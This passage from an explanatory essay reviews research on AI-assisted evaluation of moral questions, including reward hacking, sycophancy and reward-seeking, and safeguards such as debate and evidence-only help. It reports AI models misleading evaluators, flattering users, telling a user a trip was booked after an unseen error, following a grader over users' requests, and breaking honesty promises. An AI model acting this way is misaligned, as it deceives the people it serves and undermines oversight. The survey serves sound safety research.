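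In another test, they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which may also depend on the model or the prompts. But their definition would not catch a model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

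The original team replied that flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also pointed out that they never told the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper didn't mention the cuts and presented its training as standard. They think a company that found such cuts in its own training would treat them as major bugs.

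Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so their repair doesn't show how often people would accept the new model's wrong answers. They didn't repair the version with the other reward model, although it had the same fault, and they didn't retrain the programming models. In the programming experiment, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. Their critique therefore removes most of the support that the reading task gave to the claim about standard training, but weakens the programming result less.

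The flawed version of the reading task may be the more relevant one for questions like the dementia case. The repair worked because the story contained the right answer and the reward model could read it. A reward model trained on moral verdicts can't look up the right answer, even with more text, so it learns only which answers people approved of. The comparison isn't exact, because people judging a moral argument can have the relevant considerations in front of them and may reject a bad argument.

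### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in commercial products, but because of feedback from users, not hired annotators. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company attributed the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

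Researchers including Carroll studied the risk in 2024 with simulated users. They collected a model's conversations, trained it towards those that earned the best feedback and away from those that earned the worst, and repeated the process with the updated model. In one example, the model tried to book a trip and received an error message that the user couldn't see. It told the user to expect the boarding pass details and said it was excited about the trip. The models also learned to recognise, from small differences in context, which users would reward this kind of behaviour, so a developer who tested such a model while posing as a sceptical user might see nothing wrong.

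Annotators are harder to exploit in this way than users. They usually follow written instructions and judge answers to somebody else's question, and the developer can check their work. A user rates a conversation about her own life, and may rate a pleasant falsehood highly because she won't discover the truth until later. The model can also adapt to each user during the conversation.

An evaluator who uses an AI assistant is both an annotator and a user. The developer pays and instructs her, but the assistant talks to her while she is forming her opinion. If the assistant's reward depends on her verdict, the evidence about users probably applies to her as well.

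### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a simple way to win approval, and the people who give feedback can encourage it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that evaluators approve of flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic. A reward model trained on evaluators' choices can learn the same preferences.

Agreeing with someone can affect her judgment by making her more confident in her existing view, as it did when Costello and colleagues' AI argued for conspiracy theories that people already half-believed. Sycophancy may also explain why the AI conversations in Hewitt and colleagues' study didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Neither study shows that training on approval was responsible, because Costello and colleagues told their AI which side to take and Hewitt and colleagues didn't test for sycophancy.

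A developer could easily miss the assistant's effect on a grade. Suppose the evaluator mentions that she leans towards answer B, which would set the man's request aside, and the assistant responds with five facts about how content he seems. She would have picked B anyway, so comparing her choices before and after she reads these facts shows no change. But the facts may have raised her confidence from 55% to 75%, and she may never hear the reasons that would have led her to pick A.

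### Models that follow their grader

A model can become sycophantic by picking up habits that happen to please people. It could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The grader is usually an automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as it rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that is trying to do what the developer wants.

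*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers didn't state these preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test and answer accordingly.

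Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If *R* is the rate at which a model breaks the promise, the influence of the grader is

gap = *R*(grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty) − *R*(grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the leadership. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model at an earlier and a later stage of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

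| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later model had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to be dishonest. But it became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

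Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in choices where neither option was better, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages of the run increasingly followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of the trend varied. The models sometimes wrote out their reasoning. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that the grader rewarded even ones, so it disregarded the request. Training a different model to cheat on tests also raised its average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

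These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, which is a step towards swaying a human judge. But the grader in these experiments was a program that scored code, and a model doesn't have to persuade a program. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and suggest that the same model might try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

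In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

### How an unrewarded habit can spread

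Training can make a habit more common even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose an assistant writes four vivid briefings and six plain ones on the dementia case, and evaluators approve three of each. If the model were then trained to imitate only the six approved briefings, half of its new briefings would be vivid, up from 40%.

Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. Let *z* be 1 for a vivid briefing and 0 for a plain one, and let *r* be 1 if evaluators approve the briefing. In this simple case, the change in the share of vivid briefings is

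Δ*z̄* = Cov(*z*, *r*) / *r̄* = 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1

The covariance measures how much vividness and approval vary together, and *r̄* is the average approval. If evaluators had approved vivid and plain briefings equally often, the covariance would have been zero and the share would have stayed at 40%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a small simulation, traits positively correlated with the reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, although the reward never depended on them. A trait that appeared in none of the outputs couldn't spread. Approval therefore couldn't reinforce one-sided briefings in an assistant that never gave them, but language models already vary in which facts they mention.

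The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes similar predictions for a full language model, based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much advantage it gives under the reward. The model's developers used these predictions to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. Formatting is easy to recognise, but a developer who wanted to suppress one-sided briefings would first need a way to measure what they leave out.

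The variety of training may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures spread a trait. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only with that kind. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, proposed the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate by the end if training was varied enough.

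If this is right, training an assistant on many subjects wouldn't necessarily stop it from exploiting its evaluators. Tricks that work only on a single subject, such as euthanasia or tax policy, would be less likely to succeed, but the training would favour any approach that wins over evaluators on every subject, which might include confident language.

### From code and stories to moral questions

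The experiments by Wen, Chandna and Højmark and their colleagues used reading comprehension and code. Extending their results to moral views is an inference, but there is reason to expect the problem to be worse there. In the repaired reading task, being right was an effective way to earn the reward. There is no answer key for a briefing about the man with dementia, so a slanted briefing that wins more approval doesn't lower the assistant's measured accuracy.

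The large UK study showed that deliberately selecting a model's replies for persuasion can make it better at changing political views. Ordinary approval is a different signal, because someone can approve of an answer that didn't change her mind or dislike one that did.

Disagreement among evaluators could also limit the effect. If half of them favour honouring the man's request and half favour setting it aside, a one-sided briefing may lose as many approvals as it gains, and a reward model trained on all their verdicts might score balanced briefings higher. This protection would weaken if the assistant could tell which side each evaluator was on, much as the models trained on simulated users learned to tell which users were gameable.

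Højmark and colleagues' method could help to test this, since it doesn't require a correct answer. A developer could teach one copy of an assistant that evaluators favour earlier wishes and another that they favour present contentment, while telling each copy that users want the opposite. If the first copy led with the man's signed request and the second with how much he enjoys his days, the assistant would be fitting its briefings to its graders. To find out whether training on approval had also made it better at changing their minds, the developer would have to show people briefings written before and after that training and compare how much each set changed their views.

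## Tests of safeguards for AI-assisted evaluation

A developer that can't be sure its assistant is unbiased can still control what the evaluator sees of the assistant's work, and when. It could withhold the assistant's verdict, give the evaluator a second assistant that argues the other side, or ask for her own opinion first. Researchers have mostly tested such safeguards on questions with known answers, so they can tell whether the help improved people's judgment.

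### Showing the evidence without the verdict

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, a team at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. More careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The team also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

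Overall, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. Help from the AI is most likely to mislead people on sentences like these, so the team used them to compare nine forms of help with no help. The table gives people's accuracy with some of these forms.

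| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |
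| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No detectable change | No detectable change |

People who saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning relied on the verdict too much, even though the instructions warned that it could be wrong. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But when the AI was right, people who saw only the evidence did about 7 points worse than people who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

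The opposing outputs also prevented over-reliance, but they didn't help people when the AI was right. The experiment is a weak test of debate because these outputs were twice as long as the next longest form and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides, so people may have ignored them.

The benefit of showing only evidence didn't last. When the team returned to the same pool of raters, practice had raised their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences to 82.7%. Showing quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the full output, with its verdict and confidence, now reduced overall accuracy. A developer would therefore have to keep retesting a safeguard as its evaluators gained experience.

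The assistant could give an evaluator considering the man with dementia quotations from his request and from the nurses' notes, without a recommendation. This would prevent her from copying the assistant's verdict. But if all the quotations favoured honouring the request, they could still lead her to choose A, and checking that each was genuine wouldn't reveal that the selection was slanted.

A small trial of academic peer review illustrates the danger. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four AI researchers an AI's critique of one conference paper. The critique listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score. The researchers rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

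Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the ratings by pulling them towards a common starting point. With one paper and different raters, the close agreement could also be chance. If anchoring was the cause, a developer could easily misread the agreement, because agreement between evaluators usually counts as a sign that their verdicts are reliable and here it would only show that they had all read the same critique.

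### When evaluators know the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues suspected that people in Anthropic's sandwiching experiment were deferring to the chatbot. The pattern that made them suspect this also appeared in a replication, although it doesn't explain the gains on the story questions. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, on topics that few participants would know anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

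In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with two options. For each question, they answered on their own, questioned a chatbot and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The chatbot, when asked directly, was right on three of the four questions, so people would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer.

Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options before they started chatting. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

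Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people had answered correctly although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20, the chatbot had given the right answer this time. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. Catching contradictions wouldn't help against a model that made consistent mistakes, or against a slanted briefing, since five true facts that all favor one side needn't contradict each other.

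The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who did their research without AI help also averaged 73%.

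The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the experiment, when people earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who verified one claim in the AI's argument may have taken this as support for the whole argument. Still, people did learn something, since they moved less towards the AI's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

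An evaluator could make the same mistake on the dementia question. If she checks each fact in a slanted briefing and finds it true, she may become surer of the briefing's conclusion without looking for facts against it.

Hiding the AI's answer may not be enough to prevent this, because the evaluator can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. They give the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it is aligned. She knows what the model would say, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues add that their disappointing results apply only to the simple methods they tried and provide little evidence about oversight methods in general.

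### Debates with human judges

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In one such experiment in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that non-expert human judges answered correctly up to 88% of the time. They also tested a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The more capable this adviser was, the more often judges agreed with it and the less accurate they became.

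Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on many kinds of task, with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Moral questions usually resemble this case. Assistants may know more about dementia than the evaluator, for example, but they have no hidden text that contains the answer.

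Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people who already had strong opinions. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Each judge recorded a verdict on a factual claim about the disease, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy arguing an assigned side, which was correct about half the time.

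| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups, although its advantage over the single adviser wasn't statistically significant among sceptics. After a debate, judges also had a better sense of how likely they were to be right, though they were still overconfident. The single adviser did the most damage when it argued for a falsehood against a judge who had started out right, and about half of these judges gave up the correct answer.

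This comparison depends heavily on how often the single adviser is right. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges reached the correct answer in 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for it, but in only 37% of the others. If those rates held, an adviser right about 70% of the time would do as well as debate, and a more reliable one would do better. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any oversight method had beaten an adviser free to choose its own answer.

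Debate could still be worthwhile as a safeguard against the cases where a usually reliable adviser is wrong. On moral questions, nobody knows which cases those are or how often they occur.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which each judge saw only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence the result. The questions covered scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve with a single adviser.

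These judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. They also may not have learned much about the wider subject. When Carro and colleagues asked other judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase could easily have been due to chance.

Combining several people's judgments with a weighted vote raised panel accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussion among judges could be harmful. In panels whose members were too alike, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer was persuaded to change it. The opposite happened in more diverse panels. Replacing people with AI judges wasn't a reliable solution, because debate made some models more accurate and others apparently less so.

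### Recording an opinion first, or judging again later

Asking the evaluator for her opinion before she gets any help takes only a minute or so. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research in which this made people less likely to over-rely on an AI's advice. It also gives the developer a record of how much the assistant changed her opinion. But Rahman, Recchia, Carro and their colleagues asked for a first opinion in all their experiments, so the results can't show how much difference it made. Giving a first opinion clearly wasn't enough to protect judges from a single adviser that was wrong. It might even make some evaluators defend their first answer against good reasons to change it.

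A developer could also ask the evaluator for a second verdict after a delay. In the large UK study of political persuasion, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later experiments that pitted AI against human persuaders, most of the AI's effect had disappeared when researchers asked people again after five to ten months. The freelancers became more confident in wrong answers over twenty minutes, which suggests that a delay that short isn't enough. But a long delay would slow down training, and the evaluator might forget good reasons along with bad ones. The developer could give her a plain list of the facts, without the assistant's commentary, but someone would have to decide which facts to include.

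### Separate panels with different assistants

Suppose a developer randomly divides 100 evaluators into two equal panels. One panel's assistant begins with the man's earlier wishes, while the other's begins with his present contentment. If 35 of the 50 people in the first panel approve of honouring the request and only 20 of 50 in the second do, the 30-point gap is probably due to the assistants. The developer could then give these verdicts less weight in training, or none.

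Lyu and colleagues' two versions of GPT-4o made people's moral scores diverge in much this way, although the study wasn't testing a safeguard. Comparing separate panels can therefore reveal an assistant's influence even when there is no correct answer.

Comparisons between the panels can't show which one judged better. They also wouldn't reveal a slant that both assistants shared, for example if neither mentioned the burden on the nurses who would have to help carry out the request. And the developer needs more evaluators, because small panels could easily differ by chance.

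### Transparency and missing context

Tarsney proposes that anything an AI writes should come with the exact model version, the prompt and the full, unedited output. Readers could then see whether anyone had told the assistant to favour answer A or had removed inconvenient paragraphs from its output. In one of the persuasion experiments, people who saw a chatbot's exact instructions beforehand were less influenced by it, which is some evidence that such disclosure works.

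These rules are less useful if the slant comes from training. A developer might ask the assistant to explain the main considerations in the case, which is a harmless request. If training on approval had taught the assistant to leave out how much the man enjoys his days, neither the prompt nor the full output would show that anything was missing.

Tarsney also proposes dealing with omissions directly, using a separate "defensive" AI that would read each statement and add the context readers need to avoid being misled. Unlike a debater, it wouldn't argue for an answer, and the original assistant couldn't reply. For example, it could add a note to the slanted briefing saying that the man laughs with the nurses and doesn't seem to be in distress. Developers could train it by rewarding notes that bring people closer to the views they reach after a long inquiry, or by having people investigate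 a statement themselves and then score the notes.

The evaluator would then depend on the defensive AI's judgment of what is relevant. Tarsney thinks a legal requirement to use such systems would be desirable only with strong assurances of political neutrality, for example if the human feedback came from a random sample of the population. Even then, the notes might leave out whatever that population tends to overlook.

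Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, tested a related idea with AI judges. They had a small language model comment on each of 300 poems twice, once after a request to be objective and once after the user said they liked the poem. A judge that saw one comment at a time scored the second as more sycophantic in only 42% of cases. This rose to 77% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest and showed the judge the resulting comment next to the original.

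The honest alternatives also made several kinds of manipulation easier to detect. But they raised the manipulation scores of ordinary answers too, though by less, so a developer using this method might get more false alarms. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test human judges, who might find the comparison less useful or pay less attention to it.

### From factual questions to moral ones

There is some reason to think that developers could find the best safeguard by testing on questions with known answers, then use it for moral questions. People probably defer to confident advisers and look for confirmation on both kinds of question. The claims about COVID-19 were also politically charged, which makes them more like moral questions than most exam questions are.

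But some safeguards may work only for questions that have a correct answer. Quotations can help someone check a factual sentence because good evidence about it tends to support one side, whereas good evidence about the man with dementia supports both. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the most common tactic was presenting conflicting evidence, used in about two-thirds of cases. By contrast, two debaters discussing euthanasia might agree on all the evidence and disagree only about how much an earlier wish should count.

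Leaving the easy cases to the AI, as the DeepMind team did, would be even harder to justify, because nobody can check whether an AI is usually right when it is 95% confident about a question like euthanasia. The DeepMind team could check against its labels that the fact-checker was usually right when it was confident.

Safeguards that work in one factual setting don't always work in another. Quotations helped new raters but not practised ones. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but the opposing outputs in the DeepMind experiment had no detectable effect. Developers should therefore be cautious about assuming that a safeguard will work on moral questions, where failure would be harder to notice.

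A safeguard's failure would be harder to notice on moral questions, because nobody can tell over-reliance from learning without a correct answer. Suppose a safeguard is so tedious that evaluators stop reading what the assistant writes. On factual questions, the developer could tell from their accuracy that they were no longer getting any help. On a moral question, the developer would see only that the evaluators rarely changed their minds, and might conclude that the safeguard was protecting them from manipulation.

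### An experiment without an answer key

Researchers could test a safeguard on moral questions by deliberately slanting the AI's briefings. For each of several cases like that of the man with dementia, they would collect ten facts, five on either side, that people with opposing views accept as true and relevant. They would randomly assign each participant an AI briefing based on either the five facts in favour of honouring the request or the five against. Half of each group would also have the safeguard.

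Without a safeguard, the two briefings should lead the groups to different verdicts. The gap between the groups shows how much the choice of facts affects their verdicts. A good safeguard would narrow this gap, which researchers can measure without knowing which verdict is right.

The experiment also has to detect safeguards that work only by making people ignore the assistant. To test for this, researchers could change the case so that nearly everyone would agree about it, for example by having the assistant report that a relative had forged the man's signature. Almost nobody who took this in would still want the doctors to honour the request. The invented figures below show how the two measures would work together.

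| Safeguard | Approve after the briefing in favour | Approve after the briefing against | Gap in points | Approve when the assistant reports a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 | 5% |
| Verdict withheld | 66% | 44% | 22 | 5% |
| Opposing assistant | 58% | 50% | 8 | 7% |
| Warnings so long that people stop reading | 52% | 49% | 3 | 40% |

In this example, the opposing assistant is the best safeguard. It removes most of the effect of the slant, and people still respond to important news. The long warnings do better on the gap, but they are the worst safeguard because, as the last column shows, many people missed a fact that should have settled the matter.

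To find out whether results on factual questions carry over to moral ones, the same participants would also judge factual claims after reading deliberately slanted briefings. If the safeguards ranked in much the same order on both, developers would have some reason to rely on the factual tests, which are easier to run. If an opposing assistant narrowed the gap on claims about vaccines but not on euthanasia, developers would have to test it on moral questions directly.

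The experiment would need roughly 800 participants in each of its four groups, or about 3,200 in all, to reliably detect that a safeguard had narrowed the gap by 10 points on a single yes-or-no question. Fewer would be enough if each person judged several cases or gave a rating from 0 to 100. A sample of 3,200 is within the range of the persuasion studies, some of which had many more participants.

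A narrow gap would show that the verdict didn't depend much on which facts the assistant chose, but the verdict could still be wrong. Researchers could add a group that studied all ten facts for several days without AI and compare its views with those of the assisted groups, which would bring the experiment closer to the comparison with informed reflection that Tarsney recommends. But the result would again depend on who chose the ten facts. Researchers could ask people on each side of the euthanasia debate to choose five, then repeat the experiment with a list drawn up by different people to see whether the safeguards still ranked in the same order.
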